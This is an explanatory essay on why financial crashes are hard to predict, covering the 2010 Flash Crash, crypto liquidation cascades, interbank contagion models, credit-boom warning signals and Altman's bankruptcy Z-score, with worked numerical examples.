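Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in *The Flash Crash* that prices fell so far partly because arbitrage between futures and shares broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect the two markets, so a seller of futures also benefits from buyers of shares. When they stop, the seller depends on buyers of futures alone. They estimate that this happened at about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, so it can help explain the final plunge but not the start of the fall.

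In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) compared the afternoon of the 2010 crash with that of 9 August 2011, when the market was under similar stress but did not crash. They found similar price movements and message traffic on both days until the 2010 plunge. They consider the regulators' explanation sufficient, namely that a large order was badly executed in unsettled conditions.

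They also built a simulation in which ordinary traders place orders at random. Two fast traders copy them until the price moves at least two steps in one direction, then trade in that direction and push the price further. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in a crash, which Aldrich and colleagues defined as a move of more than 5 per cent up or down within a minute. In the last column, ordinary traders sell slightly more often than they buy, to represent a large order.

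| Share of steps in which an ordinary trader acts | Crashes without the large order | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 20% | 72 | 85 |

In the simulation, the number of ordinary traders matters more than the large order. Reducing participation from 80 to 60 per cent without the order raises the number of crashes from 0 to 45. Adding the order then raises it from 45 to 54. These numbers depend on the simple rules that Aldrich and colleagues gave the fast traders, so they can't be read as probabilities for the real market.

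Two single-day sales at least as large had taken place in the twelve months before the Flash Crash, one of them by the same company, without a comparable crash. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The sale seems to have set off the fall, while the shortage of buyers and the rule that tied selling to volume made it so deep.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

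Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders without intending to trade, to give others a false impression of supply or demand, and cancels them before anyone accepts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 and admitted making at least 12.8 million dollars from the scheme. The CFTC (2016) announced that he also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after the government told the court about his "extraordinary cooperation". The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he had already spent four months in jail.

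Sarao's manipulation of prices that day does not show that he caused the crash. His false orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all waiting sell orders, according to court findings reported by Hedgeweek, but he cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues used data from 34 trading days to measure how such orders affect prices. Sarao typically added 2,400 contracts some distance from the current price. Orders of that size and position lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) over the next five seconds, while the crash was a fall of about 500 basis points.

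Their estimate is an average over mostly ordinary days, and the same orders could have had a larger effect in a market with few buyers left. Aldrich and colleagues say they cannot rule out that other traders' programs detected the imbalance and withdrew. But Sarao had used the same tactics on many days without a crash, so neither he nor anyone watching him could have foreseen this one.

### How forced sales cascade

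The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 started with the news that President Trump would impose an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 14 per cent from that day's high, to about 104,800 dollars, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. The main stock indices fell by more than 2 per cent, DL News reported. Within a few hours, crypto exchanges had forcibly closed more than 19 billion dollars of positions in about 1.6 million accounts. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, calls this the largest liquidation cascade on record.

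Many of these traders held perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let them bet on a price while putting up only part of the money. Using borrowed money to hold assets is called leverage, and it multiplies both gains and losses. A trader who puts up 10 dollars for a 100-dollar position loses half that money if the price falls by 5 per cent. The exchange requires traders to keep a minimum amount, called the maintenance margin. If a trader's money falls below that minimum, the exchange closes the position by selling at whatever price it can get.

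Suppose three traders each bought the same number of coins at 100 dollars, with different amounts of their own money. The exchange closes a position when the trader's own money falls to 5 dollars per coin, and each forced sale lowers the price by 2.50 dollars.

| Trader | Own money per coin | Price at which the exchange sells | Price after the forced sale, if news first lowers it to $94.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
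| Ana | $10 | $95 | $92.40 |
| Ben | $12 | $93 | $89.90 |
| Carla | $14 | $91 | $87.40 |

If the news lowers the price to 95.10 dollars, nothing further happens. If it lowers the price to 94.90, the exchange sells Ana's coins, which pushes the price below Ben's threshold. The exchange then sells Ben's coins, which pushes the price below Carla's threshold. The extra 20-cent drop turns a fall of about 5 per cent into one of almost 13 per cent.

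The outcome also depends on how easily the market absorbs sales. If each forced sale lowered the price by only 1.50 dollars, Ana's sale would bring it to 93.40 and the cascade would end there. But traders who have lost money can't buy as much, and dealers tend to withdraw when prices move quickly, so each new sale may lower the price more than the last. Economists call this a liquidity spiral. Portfolio insurers sold under a rule they had chosen, whereas here the exchange closes the trader's position.

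When a forced sale can't cover a trader's losses, exchanges can, as a last resort, close the profitable positions of traders who bet on a fall. This is called auto-deleveraging, and many exchanges used it that day. It protects the exchange from unpaid debts but can create new risks for others. A trader who owns coins and also bets on a fall is protected against both rises and falls. If the exchange closes the bet, that trader is exposed to the rest of the fall. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that this can force further positions to close.

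Someone who knew every liquidation threshold, and how far each forced sale would move the price, could see in advance that a 5 per cent fall would start a cascade, but not that the tariff announcement was coming. Outsiders can't even measure how vulnerable the market is very well, because exchanges publish the total value of open positions but not the prices at which they will force them to close. Binance, a large crypto exchange, has also stopped publishing its detailed record of past forced closures.

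### Warning signals before seven crypto crashes

In a preprint dated July 2026, Garcia Seuma tested whether critical slowing down preceded seven bitcoin cascades on Binance between 2022 and 2025. The tests used the price and four measures of traders' positions and orders. Garcia Seuma subtracted a moving average from each series, used Kendall's τ to test whether variance and lag-1 autocorrelation rose over the one to three days before each crash, and repeated every test with 39 combinations of window settings.

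The October 2025 crash suggested that researchers had been looking for slowing in the wrong variable, but the other crashes did not support this idea. In the October 2025 data, autocorrelation in the price rose significantly with only 4 of the 39 settings, compared with 23 for open interest (the total value of open positions) and 29 for the balance between buyers and sellers initiating trades.

| Crash | Price | Open interest | Balance of buying and selling |
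|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022, collapse of the Terra currency | 67% | 38% | no data |
| November 2022, failure of the exchange FTX | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024, unwinding of loans in yen | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025, tariff shock | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025, tariffs on a date known in advance | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025, tariff shock | 10% | 59% | 74% |

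*Percentage of the 39 settings in which autocorrelation rose significantly before the crash*

A warning signal appeared in the price before five of the seven crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that in those five, bad news built up over hours or days, while in the other two the market had no time to slow down. This fits the theory, but the explanation came after the results. Even if Garcia Seuma had named the two tariff shocks in advance, a random choice of two crashes out of seven would have had a 1 in 21 chance of being right.

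It is also unclear whether the five price signals could be due to chance. The study doesn't report how often the same test finds a price signal on ordinary days, and overlapping windows make chance trends look significant. If each ordinary period had a 50 per cent chance of showing such a rise, at least five out of seven would show it 23 per cent of the time.

Garcia Seuma did check one other pattern against 300 ordinary moments. The variance of the balance between buying and selling fell before all six crashes with data, whereas critical slowing down predicts a rise. Together, the six falls are very unlikely to be due to chance, but two were within the normal range. An alarm triggered whenever the fall was among the strongest 5 per cent of those on ordinary days would have gone off before four of the six crashes. Checked once a day from May 2022 to October 2025, it would also have given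 about 60 false alarms.

This is one author's study of seven events on one exchange, so a larger sample could change the findings. Still, the example with three traders gives a reason to doubt that slowing must appear before such cascades. Small disturbances need not die out more slowly at 95.10 dollars than at 99, because the thresholds have no effect until the price reaches them. Garcia Seuma likewise suggests that these cascades may not be critical transitions, as Guttal's group concluded about stock-market crashes.

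### Stopping a fall without predicting it

Some warning signs may appear just before a crash. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) tested indicators based on orders waiting to be filled in a simulated market and checked them against real order data. They report that these could reliably signal a flash crash about one minute ahead. That would be enough time for an exchange's computers to halt trading, though a person could do little.

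A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price move. It works without a forecast or a theory of what started the fall. The one that paused the E-mini market in 2010 is designed for stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. If carrying them out would move the price by more than 6 index points, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then sets a single reopening price by auction, using all the orders received.

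The pause interrupts the feedback in two ways. Fast firms cannot pass contracts back and forth, so volume no longer speeds up the selling, and slower buyers have time to respond. In the crypto example, a pause at 92.40 dollars would give Ben time to add one dollar of his own money per coin. That would lower his threshold to 92 dollars, and the cascade would stop after one forced sale instead of three.

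Aldrich and colleagues question whether the 2010 halt worked in quite this way. From 2:42:45, delayed reports of some off-exchange trades mixed old prices with current ones in a public data feed. Aldrich and colleagues found that the market turned clearly upwards only about 15 seconds after futures trading resumed, when the delayed reports paused. Confusion over prices may have kept traders away until then, though the researchers call this idea preliminary. The regulators place the lowest futures price just before the halt, which fits their view that the halt helped. Nobody can rerun the crash without the halt, so this one case can't settle how much the halt helped.

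The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses. The futures exchange's halt stopped buying and selling together, but when individual firms paused their own systems, sell orders kept arriving and fewer buyers remained to meet them. The existing market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered that day, so the SEC and the exchanges quickly introduced a trial rule for single shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, all American markets would stop trading it for five minutes.

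A circuit breaker also gives false alarms, since it can't distinguish a cascade from a justified response to bad news. These rarely do much harm, because the pause lasts only a few seconds or minutes. But a pause helps only if buyers are willing to return. If the news has made an asset worth less, or its owners still have debts they can't pay, the price will keep falling when trading resumes.

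## The banking crisis of 2008

In 2008 banks had debts they couldn't pay, which a pause in trading could not remove. American lenders had made many home loans to people with poor credit records. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world. When house prices fell, many borrowers stopped paying. In *The Crisis* (2009), Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared the losses on these loans with the fall in stock markets that followed. In October 2007 the estimated loan losses were about 250 billion dollars, less than half of 1 per cent of the value of the world's shares. By November 2008 the world's stock markets had lost 26.4 trillion dollars, about a hundred times as much.

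Leverage accounts for part of the difference. Suppose a bank owns assets worth 100 dollars and owes 96. The remaining 4 dollars are its capital, which absorbs losses before its creditors lose anything. If the bank loses 1 dollar on mortgages, it has 3 dollars of capital and 99 dollars of assets. To bring its capital back to 4 per cent of assets without raising new money, it has to reduce its assets to 75 dollars by selling 24 dollars' worth. These sales lower the price of similar securities held by other banks, which lose capital and have to sell in turn. The same positive feedback occurred in the crypto liquidations of 2025, but in the banking crisis it ran for months instead of hours.

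Banks also owe one another money, so when one fails, the banks it owes take losses. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, lenders could not tell which other banks would lose money from its failure, and they became reluctant to lend even to sound ones. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England described the crisis in 2009 as "the behaviour under stress of a complex, adaptive network", in a speech quoted in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017).

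### Three banks in a circle of debts

When banks owe one another money, none of them can work out its losses alone. What bank A can pay may depend on what it receives from C, which depends on what C receives from B, which depends on what B receives from A. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. *Clearing Payment Vector* lists the three rules the payments must obey:

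- No bank pays more than it has.
- A bank's owners receive nothing until it has paid its debts in full.
- A bank that can't pay in full pays all its creditors the same share of what it owes them.

In this invented example, Bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $105 million, and C owes $20 million to A and $100 million to its own depositors.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets outside the three banks | 90 | 15 | 20 |
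| Due from another bank | 20 | 100 | 105 |
| Total debts | 100 | 105 | 120 |
| Capital | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Payment after A loses 40 on mortgages | 67 | 82 | 102 |

After the loss, A has 50 in outside assets. If C paid its 20 in full, A could pay B 70. B would then have 85 for C, and C would have 105 to cover debts of 120. But in that case C can't pay A in full, so A has less than 70, and the calculation has to go round again. If all three banks fail, their payments must satisfy

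A pays 50 + (C's payment)/6

B pays 15 + A's payment

C pays 20 + B's payment

C owes A 20 out of its total debt of 120, so A receives a sixth of whatever C pays. In the solution, A pays 67, B pays 82 and C pays 102. Of C's payment, 17 goes to A and 85 to C's depositors, who lose 15 although they had nothing to do with A's mortgages.

The number of failures depends on the size of the first loss. If A loses less than 10, all three banks survive. A loss between 10 and 20 brings down A alone, and a loss above 25 brings down all three.

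In the example, the owners lose their combined capital of 25 and the depositors lose 15, which together equal the 40 that A lost on its mortgages. The network determines who bears the loss but does not make it larger. Stiglitz (2017), in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, objects that models of this kind are therefore of little use for studying systemic risk, the danger that the whole financial system fails. Real bankruptcies destroy value through legal fees, hurried sales and lost business. If each failed bank in the example loses a tenth of what it has to such costs, the total loss rises from 40 to about 62, and each further bank in the circle adds to it.

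### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

It was unclear before the crisis whether more lending between banks made the system safer. A bank that lends a little to many others loses little when one of them fails, but it is also connected to more banks that might fail.

In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) studied this question with a threshold model similar to the one Watts had used for crowds. They simulated 1,000 identical banks with randomly placed loans. Each bank held 20 per cent of its assets as loans to other banks, spread evenly over its borrowers, and had capital equal to 4 per cent of its assets. They assumed a lender gets nothing back from a failed bank. If a bank has four borrowers and one fails, it loses 5 per cent of its assets, which is more than its capital, so it fails too. A bank with ten borrowers loses only 2 per cent and survives.

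They wiped out the outside assets of one randomly chosen bank, counted how many others failed, and repeated this for 1,000 networks at each average number of links. They counted a case as contagion if more than 5 per cent of the banks failed. When banks had three or four borrowers on average, this happened about 80 per cent of the time. At averages above eight, it happened at most five times in 1,000, but every bank failed each time. A bank with ten borrowers can survive the failure of one, but two failures use up its capital. In a dense network, the banks that survive the first failures are likely to have lent to several of the banks that fail next.

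As in Watts's networks, having survived past shocks is therefore weak evidence of safety. In the version of *Contagion in financial networks* that the Bank of England published after the crisis, Gai and Kapadia (2010) apply this point to the fairly large shocks that the financial system had withstood before 2007.

A general downturn erodes banks' capital, which makes the network more fragile. In the simulated system, if every bank's capital falls from 4 to 2 per cent of assets, a single failure can bring down banks with up to nine borrowers instead of four. Falling asset prices can erode capital quickly. In another version of the simulation, failed banks sell their outside assets, and selling a tenth of all such assets lowers their price by 10 per cent, so selling about a twentieth lowers it by 5 per cent. Since outside assets make up 80 per cent of each bank's total, every surviving bank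 then loses 4 per cent of its assets, which is all its capital.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the effect of dense links reverses when a loss exceeds the combined spare money of all the banks, provided that the banks owe one another enough for losses to spread. In their model, each bank must pay outsiders such as depositors before it pays other banks, and its spare money is what it has left after paying those outsiders in a normal year.

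Suppose ten banks each have 5 million dollars to spare, so the critical loss is 50 million. One bank loses 42 million. After using its own 5 million, it is 37 million short. If it owes equal amounts to the other nine, each loses about 4.1 million and survives. If the banks instead form a ring, with each borrowing from only one other, the whole 37 million falls on one creditor. That bank absorbs 5 million and passes on 32 million, the next passes on 27 million, and so on.

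| Loss at one bank | Failures if all ten lend to one another | Failures in a ring | Failures in two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42 million | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| $55 million | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A slightly larger loss turns the safest arrangement into one of the two most dangerous. The separate groups limit the damage to the banking system in the second case because the losses that five banks can't absorb fall on their depositors and other outside creditors instead of on the other five banks.

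These results help explain why experts misjudged the system before 2008. Stiglitz recalls that the US central bank thought diversification had removed the risk. He also recalls that the IMF recommended closer financial links before the crisis and worried about contagion after it. Both views can be right, depending on the size of the loss. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2017), in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, add that closer links and diversification can destabilise a system by creating closed loops of debt, around which distress can grow.

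There is less evidence that defaults spread this way. Researchers had simulated bank failures using actual or estimated data on lending between banks, and Gai and Kapadia, who surveyed this work, describe the results as mixed. The danger appeared limited in the United States and Britain and somewhat higher in Germany and the Netherlands. Battiston (2020), in a talk on *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, argues that stress tests based on Eisenberg and Noe's model make the system look too sound, because losses cannot grow in that model. In 2008 governments also rescued many banks before their creditors lost money, so nobody can observe how far defaults would have spread without the rescues.

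### What a regulator would need to know

In August 2016 Battiston, Stiglitz and three colleagues published *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, a paper on how accurately a regulator with a list of every loan between banks could calculate the danger of a crisis. FINEXUS's *PNAS Publication* (2016), an account from Battiston's research centre in Zurich, explains that small errors multiply along chains of connected banks. One important source of error is the recovery rate, the share of a loan that the lender gets back when the borrower fails.

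The paper compares three arrangements of three banks. In the star, one bank lends to the other two. In the chain, one bank lends to a second, which lends to a third. In the ring, the third also lends to the first. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation uses the formulas in Battiston's talk.

Each bank has capital of 1, and the value of its outside assets changes by a random amount between −2 and +2, with every amount equally likely. A bank that has lent nothing to a failed bank goes under if it loses more than 1, which has a probability of 25 per cent. A bank whose borrowers all fail also loses 4(1 − R), where 4 is the amount it has lent and R is the recovery rate. Its probability of failing is then

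q = (1 + 4(1 − R)) / 4

The value of q is 0.65 at a recovery rate of 60 per cent and 0.75 at 50 per cent. In the star, only one bank has lent to others, so the probability that all three fail is 0.25 × 0.25 × q. That probability is 0.25 × q² in the chain and q³ in the ring.

| Arrangement | All three fail, if lenders recover 60% | All three fail, if lenders recover 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
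| Star | 4.1% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Chain | 10.6% | 14.1% | 33% |
| Ring | 27.5% | 42.2% | 54% |

A regulator who assumes 60 per cent when the true rate is 50 therefore makes a small mistake about the star and a serious one about the ring. In general, the leading term in this sensitivity grows with the ratio of a bank's interbank lending to its largest possible outside loss, which here is 4/2 = 2. This term is proportional to the ratio in the star, to its square in the chain and to its cube in the ring. For a ratio of 3, these powers would be 3, 9 and 27. Battiston considers ratios above 1 realistic.

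(The ring's figures are for the worst case. They include situations in which each bank fails only because its borrower does, so that all three could also have survived.)

In 2008, uncertainty about recovery rates was much larger than ten percentage points. According to *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks* (2016), an auction of Lehman's bonds three weeks after its failure implied a recovery rate of 8.625 per cent. At that rate, a lender in the example would lose 3.7 on a failed borrower. This is more than its capital and largest possible gain combined, so the lender would be certain to fail. The probability that the whole chain fails would rise from 10.6 per cent, at the assumed recovery rate of 60 per cent, to 25 per cent. Battiston notes that legal proceedings after a bankruptcy can last months or years, as they did for Lehman, so the final recovery rate may remain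 unknown throughout the crisis.

Errors in the records of who lent to whom matter too. In *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, Hemenway and Khanna (2015) studied institutions that own parts of one another and suffer an extra loss if their value falls below a threshold. When outsiders own only a small part of each institution, estimating the value of one requires almost perfect information about every holding in the system. Even with complete information, calculating how many failures a small shock could cause may take an impractical amount of computation.

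The problem resembles sensitive dependence in the weather, except that errors grow along chains of debts instead of over time. A regulator who can't tell whether the ring's risk is 27 or 42 per cent can still see that it is higher than the star's, and that it rises when banks lend more relative to their capital. The regulator can make this less ambitious forecast without mapping every loan, using data on how fast lending is growing.

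### Recessions that economists did not foresee

Economists usually make more specific forecasts of how much a country's output will grow in a given year, and their record before recessions is poor. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined average private-sector forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years (one country in one year), or 12 per cent. It counted a recession as foreseen if the average forecast predicted that output would fall.

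| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 |

In January 2008 the average forecast for American growth in 2009 was about 3 per cent. Forecasters lowered it month by month over the next two years until it matched the actual result, a fall of about 3 per cent. The IMF's forecasts were no better, and those made in April of the year before each recession missed 147 out of 153. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a broader count by the economist Brigden, in which the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of the downturns by the spring of the year they occurred.

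The forecasters' main failing was that they hardly ever predicted a recession early. Only five of the 13 recessions they predicted in April of the year before happened, but that 38 per cent is about three times the base rate.

This is partly because of what they were asked to predict. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40 per cent chance that output will fall by 3 per cent and a 60 per cent chance that it will grow by 3 per cent. The average is growth of 0.6 per cent, so An and colleagues would count no warning, even though the forecaster is seriously worried. However, this can't explain most of the misses. In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was about 3 per cent growth, close to what forecasters predict for an ordinary year, so any higher risk they saw barely affected their forecasts.

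An and colleagues found that forecasters also underestimated strong booms, even in December of the boom year. This suggests that forecasters stay too close to normal growth in both booms and recessions, perhaps because their models rarely produce large swings. Leaving out recessions that followed currency or debt crises made little difference to the results.

A different test is to predict which countries will suffer most, but not when. The economists Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tried this after the event in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009). They used changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates to measure how badly 107 countries had fared in 2008. They then looked for links to more than sixty possible causes, including bank regulation, house prices and foreign debts. Most commonly cited causes had no clear link to how badly a country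 fared. They concluded that early-warning systems were unlikely to work, since these must also predict the timing.

### Credit booms as a warning

Tests for critical slowing down in share prices gave no reliable warning of the 2008 crisis either, but share prices may have been the wrong data to test. Economists in a long tradition associated with Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger argue that banking crises follow periods of easy lending. In good times, lenders and borrowers become too optimistic, debts grow, and prices rise because people buy with borrowed money. When the optimism proves mistaken, many borrowers struggle to repay their debts at the same time.

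Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested this idea in *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), using data on 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008. They found that rapid growth in lending made a crisis modestly more likely. An increase of one standard deviation in a year's credit growth raised the probability of a crisis over the next five years by 2.8 percentage points. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues repeated this analysis on 42 countries and found almost the same increase.

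They then found that rapid credit growth and rising asset prices together gave a much stronger warning. Their data cover 1,281 country-years from 1950 to 2016. They counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30 per cent from their peak and many banks failed, or when creditors withdrew short-term funding in a panic. A crisis began in 4 per cent of country-years, or about 51 times.

"Predictable Financial Crises" defines a country as being in the red zone, or R-zone, when credit growth over the past three years is in the top fifth of the sample and the rise in asset prices is in the top third. The paper applies this rule separately to businesses and households.

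| | Business R-zone | Household R-zone |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in debt over three years, as a share of annual output | more than 9 percentage points | more than 7.6 percentage points |
| Rise in asset prices over three years, after inflation | shares up more than 30% | homes up more than 13% |
| Probability of a crisis within one year | 13% | 14% |
| Probability of a crisis within three years | 45% | 37% |

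In normal times, when neither credit nor asset prices are growing unusually fast, the probability of a crisis within three years is about 7 per cent. The United States was in the household R-zone from 2002 to 2006.

A country's risk of crisis also depends on booms in other countries. Germany was far from the R-zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each of the two zones. Using these global shares, Greenwood and colleagues estimated a 37 per cent probability of a German crisis within three years, and a crisis began there in 2008. The same method's estimate for the United States rose from 31 per cent in 2002 to 51 per cent in 2006.

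The rule produces many false alarms, as 55 per cent of business warnings and 63 per cent of household warnings were not followed by a crisis within three years. The American warnings of 2002 and 2003 counted as false alarms because the crisis began in 2007, more than three years later. The rule also missed 36 per cent of crises, which came without either kind of R-zone in the three years before.

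Even so, a government may do better to act at a probability of 40 per cent, for example by raising interest rates or requiring banks to hold more capital. It gains on average if a needless intervention costs less than two-thirds as much as failing to act before a crisis. At the normal probability of 7 per cent, a needless intervention would have to cost less than about a thirteenth as much. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that never acting makes sense only if false alarms are extremely costly, perhaps implausibly so.

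Greenwood and colleagues analysed these booms already knowing about 2008, which is one reason for caution. The cut-offs for the top fifth and top third come from the full sample, which no forecaster in 2005 could have had. They repeated the analysis using only data available at each date, and again with the sample ending before 2008, and found similar results both times. These checks are reassuring, but they can't show that an economist in 2005 would have chosen this pair of variables. Many of the crises were also part of the same international episode, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 51 separate crises would.

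Machine-learning models can search for more complicated combinations of warning signs, but published tests have given conflicting results on whether this improves predictions. In *Does Machine Learning Help Us Predict Banking Crises?* (2019), Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz trained several such models on data up to a given date, then tested them on later years. The models fitted past crises very closely, but logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, predicted the later ones better. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues found the opposite in *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction* (2023), using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. Most of their machine-learning models outperformed logistic regression on data not used to train them. The most useful predictors were credit growth and the gap between long-term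 and short-term interest rates.

How well a model appears to predict crises depends on which data researchers hold out for testing. If they hold out random country-years, the model can learn from Spain's crisis in 2008 and then "predict" Ireland's, using information that a forecaster in 2006 did not have. Training only on earlier years is fairer, but it leaves few crises to learn from, and a flexible model can easily fit the peculiarities of a few dozen events rather than general patterns.

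### Whether the findings conflict

The poor record of recession forecasts is compatible with the success of the R-zone. A country that has just entered the business R-zone has a 13 per cent chance of a crisis in the next year, so the best single guess is still that no crisis will begin. A forecaster who always made this guess for such countries would be right 87 per cent of the time but miss every crisis. The forecaster could still correctly say that the risk was about three times its usual level. Recession forecasts and the R-zone also concern different events, since many recessions happen without a banking crisis.

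Rose and Spiegel's result is harder to reconcile with the R-zone, because they were not trying to predict a date and included some of the same warning signs. The results may differ partly because Rose and Spiegel looked at each country's own weaknesses and left out contagion between countries. Germany had no boom at home, and its risk showed up only when Greenwood and colleagues included booms in other countries. The R-zone also depends on credit and asset prices rising together, which a model that adds up separate causes can miss. Finally, Rose and Spiegel measured damage to the whole economy, and a country can lose exports and see its share prices fall without a crisis in its own banks.

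Some of the disagreement probably remains. Knowing that credit is growing dangerously fast in a third of countries is useful for judging the risk to the world's banks, but much less useful for predicting which countries will suffer most. That depends partly on who has lent to whom and how much they will recover, which Battiston and colleagues found hard to know accurately enough. In 2006 an economist using the R-zone method could have put the chance of an American banking crisis within three years at about one in two, but could not have used it to predict that Lehman Brothers would fail or that this would happen in September 2008.

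## Bankruptcies and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

Forecasts of which companies will fail are easier to test than forecasts of crashes. Some companies go bankrupt every year, so researchers can learn from hundreds of cases and check their methods on hundreds more. One of the best-known methods is the Z-score, which the economist Edward Altman published in 1968 and which analysts still use. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, gives it in this form:

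Z = 1.2 X1 + 1.4 X2 + 3.3 X3 + 0.6 X4 + 1.0 X5

A low score means a company is in danger of bankruptcy. The table shows the score for a hypothetical manufacturer with assets of 100 million dollars, in a good year and in the bad year that follows.

| Ratio | Good year | Points | Bad year | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1: short-term assets minus short-term debts, divided by total assets | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
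| X2: profits kept in the firm since its founding, divided by total assets | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| X3: profit before interest and taxes, divided by total assets | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| X4: market value of the shares, divided by total debts | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| X5: sales, divided by total assets | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Z-score | | 3.02 | | 1.77 |

Altman compared 33 manufacturers that went bankrupt between 1946 and 1965 with 33 survivors of similar size in the same industries. He used a statistical procedure to find the weights that moved the two groups' scores as far apart as possible relative to the variation within each group. The bankrupt firms scored −0.29 on average and the survivors 5.02. A cutoff of 2.675 gave the fewest errors, but firms of both kinds scored between 1.81 and 2.67. Altman later recommended 1.81 as the more realistic cutoff. The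 invented firm scores above both cutoffs in the good year and below both in the bad one.

| Accounts used | Bankrupt firms caught | Survivors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last before bankruptcy, on average 7½ months ahead | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| One year earlier, about 20 months ahead | 23 of 32 (72%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |

With accounts from three years before bankruptcy, the score identified only 48 per cent of the bankrupt firms. These tests overstate the method's accuracy, because Altman had used the same firms to set the weights. But he also tried it on 25 other bankrupt firms, and it identified 24. It wrongly flagged 14 of 66 manufacturers that had lost money in 1958 or 1961 without going bankrupt.

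### Ten thousand firms

Half the firms in Altman's original sample went bankrupt. Among ordinary firms the base rate is far lower, and this changes the meaning of a warning. If b is the base rate, h the share of failing firms that a method catches and f the share of survivors that it flags, then

share of flagged firms that fail = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 firms will fail in the year the forecast covers.

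| Error rates | Failing firms flagged, of 100 | Survivors flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged firms that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample, one year ahead | 94 | 297 | 24% |
| Original sample, two years ahead | 72 | 594 | 11% |
| Late 1990s, cutoff of 1.81 | 84 | 1,980 | 4% |

Even with the best error rates, about three in four flagged firms survive. The last row uses Altman's later figures. The score still flagged 84 per cent of firms that defaulted between 1997 and 1999, but by then about a fifth of American industrial firms scored below 1.81.

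A warning that raises the risk of failure from 1 to 24 per cent is still valuable to a bank deciding what interest to charge. A flagged firm would be more likely to fail than to survive only if the method flagged fewer than 1 per cent of survivors. Altman's sample of 33 survivors was too small to establish a rate that low, because one error in 33 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 16 per cent.

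The base rate also changes from year to year. *In Search of Distress Risk* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2008) counted failures among listed American firms, including defaults and removals from the stock exchange for financial reasons. The failure rate was 0.15 per cent in 1973 and 3.67 per cent in 2001. With Altman's original one-year error rates, the same warning would have meant a 4 or 5 per cent chance of failure in 1973 and a 54 per cent chance in 2001.

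### Why accuracy fades with time

Robert Merton proposed a theory of default in 1974. A firm has assets worth V, which fluctuate randomly, and debts D that fall due after T years. If the assets are then worth less than the debts, the firm defaults. Let σ be the typical size of a year's percentage change in the assets. Leaving out expected growth, the firm's safety margin is

distance to default = ln(V/D) / (σ√T)

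This is the number of standard deviations by which the assets would have to fall. The table compares two firms with assets of 100 and a σ of 20 per cent.

| Debts due in | Chance of default with debts of 50 | Chance of default with debts of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| Five years | 6% | 21% |

The weaker firm is about 140 times as likely as the stronger one to default within one year, but only 3.5 times as likely within five years. Today's accounts are less useful for telling the two firms apart over longer periods because more chance events can affect either firm.

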